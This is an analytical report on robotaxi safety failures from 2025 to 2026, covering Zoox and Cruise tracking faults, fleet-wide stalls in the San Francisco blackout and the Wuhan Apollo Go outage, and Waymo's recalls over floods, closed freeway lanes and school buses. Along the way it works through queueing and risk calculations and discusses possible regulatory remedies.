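Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) traces the fault to software that could lose track of a person lying at certain positions immediately next to the car. This could happen when the car was stationary, moving at less than 0.5 metres per second or about to set off. The recall covered 270 vehicles. Zoox paused all its driverless operations after the incident and restarted them once it had installed new software on 21 May. Cruise, however, had kept its fleet running after the October crash, although its engineers had raised the question of grounding it.

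In both cases the software lost track of someone lying close to the car. But the Cruise car had recognised a collision and was responding to it, while Zoox describes its taxi only as starting to move. A rule against moving after any collision with a person would have stopped the Cruise car, but it would have helped the scooter rider only if the taxi had registered the impact.

Zoox says that the tracking fault poses no risk at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote staff. Cruise's car lacked this valuable separation. Its collision detector took the location of the impact from the tracking software, so when the software lost track of the pedestrian, the car also chose the wrong response. But Zoox does not say whether its impact system detected the scooter on 8 May. It also does not say whether an alert keeps the car stationary until someone has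 looked, which would be necessary if a person were lying beside the wheels.

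## Waymo and Baidu: whole fleets stopped in the road

Staying still and waiting for remote assistance would have prevented the dragging in the Cruise crash. Stopping may be reasonable when one car needs help, but it can do serious harm when a large part of a fleet stops at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many Waymo cars stood waiting for remote assistance that they blocked streets. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China.

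### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the area. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says the car then waits at the junction until someone answers, usually soon.

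The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for five hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and cars stood waiting at junctions where the signals were out. The filing gives no reason for the timing, though dusk and the evening traffic peak both came at about that time.

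Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 p.m. and directed its cars to park or return to their depots. It may have acted partly at the request of the mayor, Daniel Lurie. The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (2025) reports that he had called Waymo that day to ask it to remove the cars immediately.

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its public account of the event, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. According to the filing, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve it.

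Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include some with other causes, such as congestion. Even so, there was about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is almost twice the number of Waymo cars in the area, so SFCTA must be counting stops, including repeat stops by the same car.

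The number of stops is also a poor measure of the harm, which depended on where the cars were. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes video of fire engines and city buses stuck behind stationary cars.

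### What Waymo changed, and what its critics asked

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was young, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the company apologised and said it had given its emergency-hotline staff more training and set up a system to deal with the most urgent problems first.

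Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" more than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports his view, since Waymo had known about dark traffic signals for five hours when the requests surged, and then took almost another hour to suspend the service.

Before Waymo explained the stoppages, Bryant Walker Smith considered three possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the assistants' advice, or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's later account points to the queue of requests, and its new triage system suggests that the order in which staff answered them was part of the problem.

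Smith also questions whether a car that waits like this performs its own fallback, as Level 4 requires. He argues that Level 3 may be the better classification if the car just pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. Level 3 would also be an awkward fit, because it relies on a person who is ready to take over, and on 20 December those people were busy with other cars. Smith proposes a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

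Waymo was slow to release the data needed to check its explanation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that on 9 January the company refused to give regulators the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, but released it three weeks later. At the March hearing it still would not disclose how long cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it has for each car. Without the staffing figure, nobody outside the company can calculate how large a surge it could handle. In a letter to NHTSA, US Senator Markey (2026) calls the whole industry "deeply opaque" about its human operators and asks the agency to investigate.

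### How a short surge creates a long queue

Suppose cars send 30 requests a minute for 10 minutes, and 20 remote assistants each handle one request a minute. The queue grows by 10 cars a minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests received | Requests answered | Cars waiting | Time to answer the newest request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 1 minute |
| 5 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 2.5 minutes |
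| 10 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 15 | 300 | 300 | 0 | – |

When the surge ends, 100 cars are still waiting, and the last one waits about 5 more minutes. If staff answer in order of arrival, the 180 cars that request help after the fourth minute each wait more than two minutes. This happens even though the staff work continuously and answer two-thirds of the 300 requests during the surge.

The same 20 people would be more than enough on an ordinary day. Suppose requests then average 10 a minute, or 100 in 10 minutes, and the cars need help independently of one another. The number of independent events typically varies by about the square root of its average, here 10. A busy 10 minutes might bring 130 requests, but the staff can handle 200 in that time.

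A blackout breaks the assumption that cars request help independently, because it can prompt every car in the area to send the same query. Average demand for help triples, and staffing based on ordinary variation doesn't allow for that. Keeping up would take 30 assistants, two-thirds of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

Waiting also creates more work for the staff. A stationary car blocks the cars behind it, which may then send requests of their own, and a crowded junction takes longer to assess. If each request takes a minute and a half instead of a minute, the staff answer only 133 during the surge. The queue reaches 167 cars, and the last one waits more than 12 minutes.

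Reducing requests is therefore very effective. In the original example, no queue forms if the cars send requests one-third less often, whereas preventing the queue by hiring would take 50% more staff. This favours Waymo's regional blackout marking. Its surge alert instead limits how long the queue can grow before someone intervenes. If the alert came two minutes into this surge, 20 cars would already be waiting.

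Triage changes which cars wait, though it does not shorten the queue. Smith noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking one another. If four cars are stuck in a line, answering the front car first can free all of them, while the last car stays blocked even if it is answered first. A system that handles each request separately cannot prioritise the front car because it does not record which cars are blocking others.

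### The Wuhan outage

Wuhan police began receiving reports of stationary Apollo Go cars at 8.57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that some cars had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

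The police said passengers had left the cars safely and nobody was hurt. GDN Online quotes a traffic officer in a video who put the number of cars at 100 or more. He added that the doors could be opened but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some people were trapped for up to two hours.

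Passengers could not rely on getting help. 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial-technology site, describes one passenger who was told on screen to expect staff within five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the emergency button and reached an agent, who blamed a "network fault" and told him he could get out. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the system cut off another passenger's emergency calls, and he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

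Police made a preliminary finding of "system failure", which means little more than that the cars malfunctioned. City transport officials said on 2 April that they were investigating the cause and would publish the result. By late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). In early September 金融科技日报 reported that Baidu had still not published the cause or the repairs.

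Press reports have gone further in explaining the outage. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after it, states that losing contact with Baidu's cloud servers triggered a minimal-risk strategy, in which the cars stopped where they were. It cites no investigation or document for this. An unnamed industry insider told another outlet that the cars had probably started a safety self-check after something unexpected.

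The evidence points to a shared cause, because so many cars on different roads would not fail independently on the same evening. A lost cloud connection would fit, and the agent's remark about the network is consistent with it. But a faulty software update or a bad command from the servers could look the same to people on the street. At least one passenger's emergency call went through, which makes a complete loss of the mobile network less likely, unless the emergency button uses a separate connection.

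The right repair depends on which of these happened. If the connection failed, the cars needed a way to reach a safer place without it, but if the onboard software failed, letting them drive on might have been dangerous.

### China suspends new permits

Baidu stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan on 1 April. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says China then suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles. Existing services elsewhere could continue, but companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities. Three national agencies had called in officials from cities with robotaxis and asked for safety reviews. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage* says the ministries did not comment and Reuters could not immediately confirm the report.

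The suspension lasted about three months. The review ended in late June, and by 24 July some cities were gradually issuing permits again, according to Bloomberg's sources. One of the first permits went to another company, Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Apollo Go cars had reappeared in Wuhan in early July, some with safety drivers, and by early August passengers could book them in three districts away from the busiest parts of the city.

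Regulators may have learned the cause during the review, but they have not published it. Until they do, other operators cannot check their own systems for the same fault, and people in Wuhan cannot judge whether Baidu has fixed it.

### Why one safe stop can become a blocked city

In a common-cause failure, one event disables many vehicles, or several supposedly independent parts, at the same time. The power cut in San Francisco did both. It darkened traffic signals, which confused the cars, and cut power at some of the facilities where Waymo keeps them. The surge in requests that followed slowed the remote assistants and the hotline that first responders use to have a car moved. In one case, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city.

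Average reliability figures can hide this risk. If a city has 800 robotaxis and each spends 0.1 per cent of its time stuck in a lane, an average of 0.8 cars are stuck at any moment. One failure a year that stops the whole fleet for two hours would raise that average by only 0.18, to about one car, but all 800 cars would be stopped in the road during those two hours.

The harm can also grow faster than the number of stopped cars. Suppose a street has two lanes in each direction, and each lane has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a stopped robotaxi on any given block. Both lanes in one direction are then blocked on one block in 10,000, and an ambulance travelling 20 blocks has a 0.2 per cent chance of finding its side of the road closed somewhere. With ten times as many stopped cars, both lanes are blocked on one block in 100, and the ambulance's chance of finding its side closed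 rises to 18 per cent.

An ambulance can sometimes use the other side of the road, so these figures are too high. But stopped cars also gather at junctions, where they cause the most disruption, and ordinary traffic soon fills the space behind them. A hundred stopped robotaxis can block the routes that drivers would use to get around a single one.

A police officer can usually wave aside a human driver in the same position, but in San Francisco first responders had to move at least two of the cars themselves. Gioino quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, as saying that her crews were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis.

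### The US regulator's warning

In a letter of 8 July 2026 to all developers of driverless systems, NHTSA (2026) reported a "clear pattern" of automated vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the argument that these were rare "edge cases" and called the problem a "functional insufficiency".

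The letter covers two failures. A car that drives past flares into a fire scene has failed to recognise the situation, as the Zoox taxi did in heavy smoke less than three weeks earlier. The other failure is blocking an ambulance. In that case the car may have stopped because it detected a problem, and better detection of flares would not get it out of the way.

Morrison said NHTSA would schedule meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and would use its enforcement powers against those who did not address significant safety concerns. But the letter does not name any company or set a test that a vehicle must pass, such as a maximum time to clear a lane. A week later, Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identified Waymo as the obvious target. It noted that NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into the issue and said it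 was unclear what penalties a company might face. Waymo declined to comment.

NHTSA was also writing new guidance and relaxing other rules. *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency's announcement accompanying the letter, says it had begun drafting its first major safety guidance for these developers since 2017. At an earlier public forum, NHTSA had listed remote assistance as a possible subject for guidance. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA promises faster work on performance standards and allows Zoox to deploy its robotaxis commercially. Guidance is voluntary, so making the letter's demands mandatory would require a standard. Waymo's 2026 recalls over floods and closed freeway lanes concern separate faults.

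### Four remedies and the risks they add

Waymo's main remedy is to let the cars proceed more often without human confirmation. This would have helped greatly in San Francisco, where the cars could usually cross junctions with unlit signals safely and were often waiting only for confirmation. But some confirmations prevent mistakes, so removing them adds risk. Suppose a car requests confirmation at one in ten of these junctions, and one answer in 100 stops it from entering when it should not. Over 7,000 crossings, the assistants would answer 700 requests and prevent seven unsafe entries.

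Marking a whole region as blacked out also replaces hundreds of separate human judgements with one. If the mark is wrong or out of date, every car in the region receives the same bad information. Even a correct mark does not describe the conditions at each junction. On 20 December, police were directing traffic at some junctions, where it would be wrong for a car to follow the four-way-stop rule.

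Another remedy is for a car to pull over before it stops, or while it waits. This keeps the lane open even if help takes an hour, and it would have reduced the harm in San Francisco even if the queue for help had been just as long. The car has to request help early, while it can still reach the kerb, because it may have no room to pull over once it is at the front of a crowded junction.

Pulling over requires more driving when the car is already uncertain, and the Cruise crash showed how dangerous that can be if someone is next to the car or under it. It also takes space. At six metres each, the 829 Waymo cars in the affected area would have filled almost five kilometres of free kerb. They would rarely all need to pull over at once, but they might in a common-cause failure. Some elevated roads have no kerb or shoulder, and the rules on where a vehicle may stop differ between jurisdictions.

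If Wuhan's cars did stop because they lost their connection, the most direct remedy is a fallback that works without a network. A car on an elevated road that can keep driving at 60 km/h without a connection reaches an exit two kilometres away in two minutes. The 100-day commentary reports that a draft of China's mandatory safety standard, completed on 16 June, would require the system to control the vehicle safely by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

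The same fallback could help when the network works but nobody answers. A car waiting 12 minutes at a junction for a busy assistant is little better off than one with no connection. Developers could set a time limit, after which the car treats help as unavailable and moves to a safer place. Waymo's cars apparently had no such limit, since the company said they wait until staff respond.

A car that loses its connection may keep driving when it should stop. The lost connection can be the first sign of a wider fault, and a disconnected car cannot receive notice that a road has closed or that its operator has taken the fleet out of service. The onboard system must therefore confirm that its own sensors and software still work, and limit how far the car travels.

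Limiting the size of fleets requires no new technology. Hector Castellanos, who drives for Uber and Lyft, told Axios that California should cap self-driving cars at 5 per cent of the state's rideshare vehicles. China's suspension of permits temporarily capped fleets by preventing companies from adding cars. In the ambulance example, halving the number of stopped cars cuts by three-quarters the chance that both lanes of a block are closed, so even a modest limit can help.

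However, a cap does not fix the fault. It may also lead to more injuries on days when the fleets work normally, since Waymo's record in the insurance institute's study suggests that robotaxis crash less often than human drivers. A statewide percentage is also a poor measure of the danger, because a small fleet concentrated in one city centre can still block its streets.

Regulators would address the problem better by letting a fleet grow only as far as its operator can show that it could clear the roads after a citywide failure, with its network down and its staff overloaded. After the blackout, Koopman similarly said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that the cars will cope with an earthquake, which could cut power and communications and block roads at the same time. Such a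 test would delay expansion and require operators to reveal their staffing ratios and response times, which Waymo has so far declined to do. A drill also cannot reproduce every disaster.

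## Waymo in 2026: floods, closed freeway lanes and school buses

During the San Francisco blackout, many Waymo cars stood still at junctions they could have crossed. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls for the opposite mistake. Its cars did not stop for a flooded road, entered closed freeway lanes, and moved off while a school bus or a police officer was still holding traffic. In several cases the software had already detected the danger.

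### Slowing for a flood without stopping

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA, the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo describes this as a general fault on faster roads, where its cars "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane. A car that enters such water can go out of control. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

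Waymo does not explain in the filing why the fault was limited to faster roads. The software may have given more weight on those roads to the danger of stopping in front of following traffic. The Zoox collisions show that this danger is real, but a car that has already slowed can stop much more gently. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, a car needs 53 metres to stop from 40 mph and only about 7.5 metres from 15 mph. Slowing was a sensible first step because it gave the car time to examine the water and still stop short of it. Driving on slowly is right for a shallow puddle, where the main risk is losing grip at speed, but in deep water a slow car can still stall or float.

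Waymo decided on a recall four days later and filed it on 6 May, before it had a final remedy. Its interim measure was to avoid driving in places and at times with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA replied that the company must file an amended report describing the remedy.

### Cars in freeway construction zones

The next recall covered 3,871 vehicles able to drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off the next lane and into an active construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

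The company gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better detection would fix the first problem, but the second can occur even when the car has recognised the cones.

A planner can give each option a penalty and choose the option with the lowest. As in the calculation for the Cruise crash, it adds up the possible harms, weighting each by its probability and severity. Suppose a car is approaching debris in its lane, and people are working behind cones in the next lane. Stopping has a penalty of 6, because traffic behind might hit the car. Continuing has a penalty of 10, because the car might hit the debris. Changing lane has a penalty of 1 for the manoeuvre, plus 40 times the software's estimate of the probability that the next lane is closed.

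The table uses illustrative figures to compare three versions of the software. The first gives the closure a probability of 90 per cent and the second 10 per cent. The third also gives it 90 per cent, but multiplies the weight of every other danger by ten.

| Option | Closure recognised | Closure missed | Closure recognised, other dangers overweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | **6** | 6 | 60 |
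| Continue in lane | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Change into the closed lane | 37 | **5** | **46** |

The first car stops, and the other two drive in among the workers. Those two mistakes look identical from outside but need different repairs. Even if engineers enabled the third car to detect the lane closure with certainty, changing lane would have a penalty of 50, which would still be the lowest of its options.

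The two faults can also combine. When the software is 90 per cent sure of the closure, it makes the wrong choice only if it overweights the other dangers by a factor of more than about seven, but when it is 50 per cent sure, a factor of just over four is enough. Faulty weights may therefore cause no trouble in tests with clear, well-lit cones but later lead the car into a closure that is harder to see.

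A rule that the car must never enter a coned-off lane would be too strict. Police sometimes direct traffic into such a lane, and swerving into an empty one may be the only way to avoid hitting a person. The rule also wouldn't help if the software failed to detect the cones.

Waymo's remedy addressed both causes and also made the cars slow down when they detect that they might be in a construction zone. Slowing reduces the harm from a wrong estimate, as gentle early braking does in the Zoox example. A car at 35 mph has 71 per cent less kinetic energy than at 65 mph, and braking at 3 metres per second squared, it can stop in 41 metres instead of 140.

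### New entries, and a ban in California

Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, and NHTSA received the first version of the construction-zone filing the next day. Waymo started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June.

In the autumn, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites a later filing, recall 26E-086, which lists eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, in coned-off lanes. None caused a collision or an injury. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November, three days before the last incidents, to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

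California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also cited an incident in which three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates it to 5 November. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday 17 November, places it "last week", which better fits the 9 November event. Either there were two groups of three cars within five days, or the sources give different dates for the same group.

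The DMV's other example was a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, highway patrol cars weave across all the lanes with their lights on to slow the traffic behind them. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates this one to 6 November and describes footage of an officer swerving in front of a Waymo car that was trying to pass. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

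The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways from 11 November and made the order public six days later. It called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents came after the restrictions and repairs that followed the May events. It wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance.

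Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but the filings do not support that description well. They list 13 entries in April and May and 11 in October and November, and several came in groups: five cars in one day in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, which makes these groups small common-cause failures. A human driver who misreads a set of cones does not make other drivers more likely to do the same. One advantage of a fleet is that its operator can stop other cars from repeating the first car's mistake, but only if it notices the mistake and blocks the route before the next car arrives.

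On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One, 26E-086, concerns closed freeway lanes and applies to all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. The final remedy is still in development, so for now the cars stay off freeways. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic.

### Moving off too early

In the school-bus cases, Waymo's cars usually slowed or stopped correctly but then moved off too soon. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road.

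NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an unintended interaction between two parts of the software. One part keeps the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, and had been in use for some time without causing this fault. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed the other part, which predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

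This shows a risk in telling developers only that their cars must not obstruct traffic. A rule that makes a car clear the way for an ambulance can also make it drive past a bus that is letting children off. The software needs an order of priority for these duties, and in this case Waymo's remedy puts staying stopped for the bus ahead of clearing the way.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo identified the fault in October 2025, while investigating a rise in cars passing stopped buses, and installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December and stressed, in describing the risk, that the cars' sensors and collision avoidance still worked as the cars passed the buses. That lowers the risk, but a child hidden from the sensors in front of a bus can step out too close for any car to stop.

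Michigan Public (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports at least five more violations after Waymo told the district it had issued a fix.

### The inquiry into the school-bus repair

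NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy works, on 6 November 2026. The agency will assess Waymo's repair and look for the causes of later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an account of the agency's document, gives the query's number as RQ26006 and quotes NHTSA as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo completed the repair.

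That is a worrying sign, but it does not show that the repair had no effect, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since the repair is much longer. Suppose there were 10 incidents a month for two months before the repair and 3 a month for eight school months afterwards. Most of the incidents (24 of 44) would have come after the repair, although the monthly rate had fallen by 70 per cent. Growth in the fleet would push the later count up further.

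Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is also limited evidence, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and pursue it, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The March date also suggests that citations continued for several months after the repair.

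The later incidents may have a different cause. Recall 25E-084 covers cars that stopped or slowed and then moved off, but a car can also pass a bus because it never recognised the stop arm. If most of the later incidents happened that way, the repair may have worked as Waymo described and still left children in much the same danger.

### When an officer disappears from view

The manual-traffic recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

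On these accounts, the car seems to have treated the officer's instruction as over once it lost sight of the officer. Uber's tracking software similarly discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. An officer's signal to stop still applies when a passing lorry blocks the car's view, so the software should store the signal until the officer gives another or there is good evidence that the officer has left.

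This also has a drawback, since an officer may finish directing traffic and walk away while the car's view is blocked. A car that waits for a new signal would then stay at the junction indefinitely. It could ask a remote assistant for help after a minute or so, but if a citywide power cut had put police at many junctions, those requests could create the kind of queue that blocked San Francisco's streets.

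### Does one repair help with the next problem?

Waymo's record on freeways gives some reason for doubt. The company took measures after the Phoenix events and changed the software after the Bay Area ones, but cars entered closed lanes again each time. The repairs did not remove the problem, though they may have reduced it. The counts alone are not enough to tell, because the number of freeway miles probably changed as well.

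The June remedy may have been too narrow, judging by its wording. It improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles when the cars detected that they might be in a construction zone. The traffic break on Interstate 280 involved emergency vehicles on a freeway, but the reports don't show a construction zone there. If the improvement depended on detecting one, it would not have applied.

Setting priorities between goals one pair at a time has a similar limit. Waymo's school-bus repair decides which of two goals comes first. A planner with 10 goals has 45 pairs, and one with 20 has 190. Many pairs will rarely conflict, but the August 2025 release shows that a change elsewhere in the software can create a conflict between goals that had not conflicted before.

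Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the difficulty is more fundamental, because driving is social as well as rule-based. A driver who has never seen a traffic break will usually work out that a police car swerving ahead with its lights on does not want anyone to pass. Hogan expects robotaxis to learn such situations one at a time, "recall by recall".

A repair may cover more than this suggests. Better recognition of cones should help on city streets as well as on freeways, and a learned model can generalize to scenes somewhat different from its training examples. Some general rules could also cover several of these faults. For example, a car that has stopped for a person or a bus should not move until it has positive evidence that the reason for stopping has gone. That rule would have helped with the school buses and the hidden officer, but not with the flood, where the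 car never stopped, or with the closed lanes.

Engineers can test how well a repair generalizes by trying it in situations they didn't use to design it. After repairing the response to cones, for example, they could test barrels, flares, parked police cars and workers with flags. If the cars improve only with cones, the underlying weakness remains.

### Taking the whole fleet off a type of road

While it works on a repair, an operator can apply a fallback to its whole fleet by narrowing the operational design domain to exclude conditions in which it cannot rely on the cars. Waymo did this for floods by adding weather-related controls and changing the cars' maps, and for closed lanes by taking the cars off freeways.

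The main advantage of restrictions is that they are quick to apply. Waymo applied its flood restrictions to all 3,791 vehicles on the day of the incident, long before it had a software remedy. The restrictions also don't require a car to judge the depth of water or choose correctly between two dangers, because they should keep it away from floodwater.

Restrictions on where the cars drive work only as well as the operator can predict where the danger will be. A closed freeway is easy to define, and a company can keep its cars off every ramp, but floods are harder to predict. Water can rise within minutes on a road that has never flooded, after a storm forecast for somewhere else. Similarly, operators can map planned construction closures, but not a traffic break that police started two minutes ago. A car caught in such a situation still needs an onboard response, and under the interim flood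 remedy it might slow down and drive on, as before.

Cars already in a restricted area when the restriction begins also need a way to leave. If an operator bars its fleet from all freeways during the evening peak, cars in the middle lane still have to reach an exit, perhaps by driving past the closure that prompted the decision.

A restriction can also move risk elsewhere. A trip that avoids the freeway takes longer and passes more junctions, pedestrians and cyclists. Passengers who don't want the longer trip may take a car with a human driver. Whether the restriction causes more harm than it prevents depends on how safe the cars are compared with human drivers on each type of road.

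It is also hard to decide when to lift a restriction. In the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times, or about once every 3.6 days. Suppose a new repair cuts this by 90 per cent, to once every 36 days. If entries were independent and the cars drove as much as before, Waymo would need about 109 days without an entry to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low. Because entries come in groups, it would need longer. Potter reports that the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, but a test fleet that drives a tenth of the distance would need ten times as long. Staging closures on a test track can speed this up, but only for the kinds of closure that engineers think of.

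In June, Waymo began resuming freeway driving nine days after it started installing the new software. That left little time to gather evidence from public roads, so Waymo must have based the decision mainly on simulation, track tests and supervised driving. The autumn entries suggest that those tests did not represent real closures well enough.

### What Waymo's crash record covers

Waymo generally responds to criticism by saying that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. Potter reports its latest figures as 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause an injury over its "rider-only" miles, which the cars drive without a person at the wheel. Analysts calculate such figures by dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven and comparing the result with an estimated rate for human drivers.

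The human crash rate is harder to estimate because the estimate has to match the roads and areas where Waymo drives and allow for minor crashes that human drivers never report. Waymo's researchers decide how to make these adjustments in its studies, but the insurance institute's separate comparison also found much lower rates of rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars therefore probably crash less often than human drivers overall, even if the exact percentages depend on the method.

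Waymo's cars could have a low overall crash rate and still be much worse than human drivers in a rare situation. Suppose one type of situation accounts for 0.5 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes, and Waymo's cars are ten times as likely to crash in it. Those crashes would equal 5 per cent of the human total. If Waymo's other injury crashes equalled another 13 per cent, Waymo's total would be 18 per cent of the human one, which matches the 82 per cent reduction that Waymo reports.

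The figures are also weak evidence about freeway driving. Waymo offers rides in 15 metropolitan areas but had offered freeway rides in only five, so most of its record probably comes from slower roads. A regulator deciding whether to allow freeway driving needs separate figures for freeways, and preferably for construction zones.

Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. None of the 11 entries in October and November caused a collision, but if the entries were independent, that record is statistically compatible with a collision risk of up to 24 per cent per entry. The true risk is probably far lower, since the cars can still brake for people they detect, though the absence of crashes so far cannot establish that. Workers on a closed freeway also rely on the closure for protection and may have their backs to traffic.

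NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, according to Claims Journal. Their investigations may provide more evidence.

For closed lanes and school buses, regulators could learn more from violations per thousand encounters. Cameras on school buses could provide the equivalent rate for human drivers, who also pass stopped buses illegally. Waymo's Safety Board considered such rates for human drivers before deciding on the school-bus recall, but the company did not include them in its filing.

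## Keeping a checked escape manoeuvre ready at every moment

Each of Waymo's recalls fixed the software's response to one kind of situation. Engineers have also developed designs that don't require them to anticipate each mistake. In these designs, the main driving software can be arbitrarily complex, but it controls the car only while a simpler, checked manoeuvre could still bring the car to safety.

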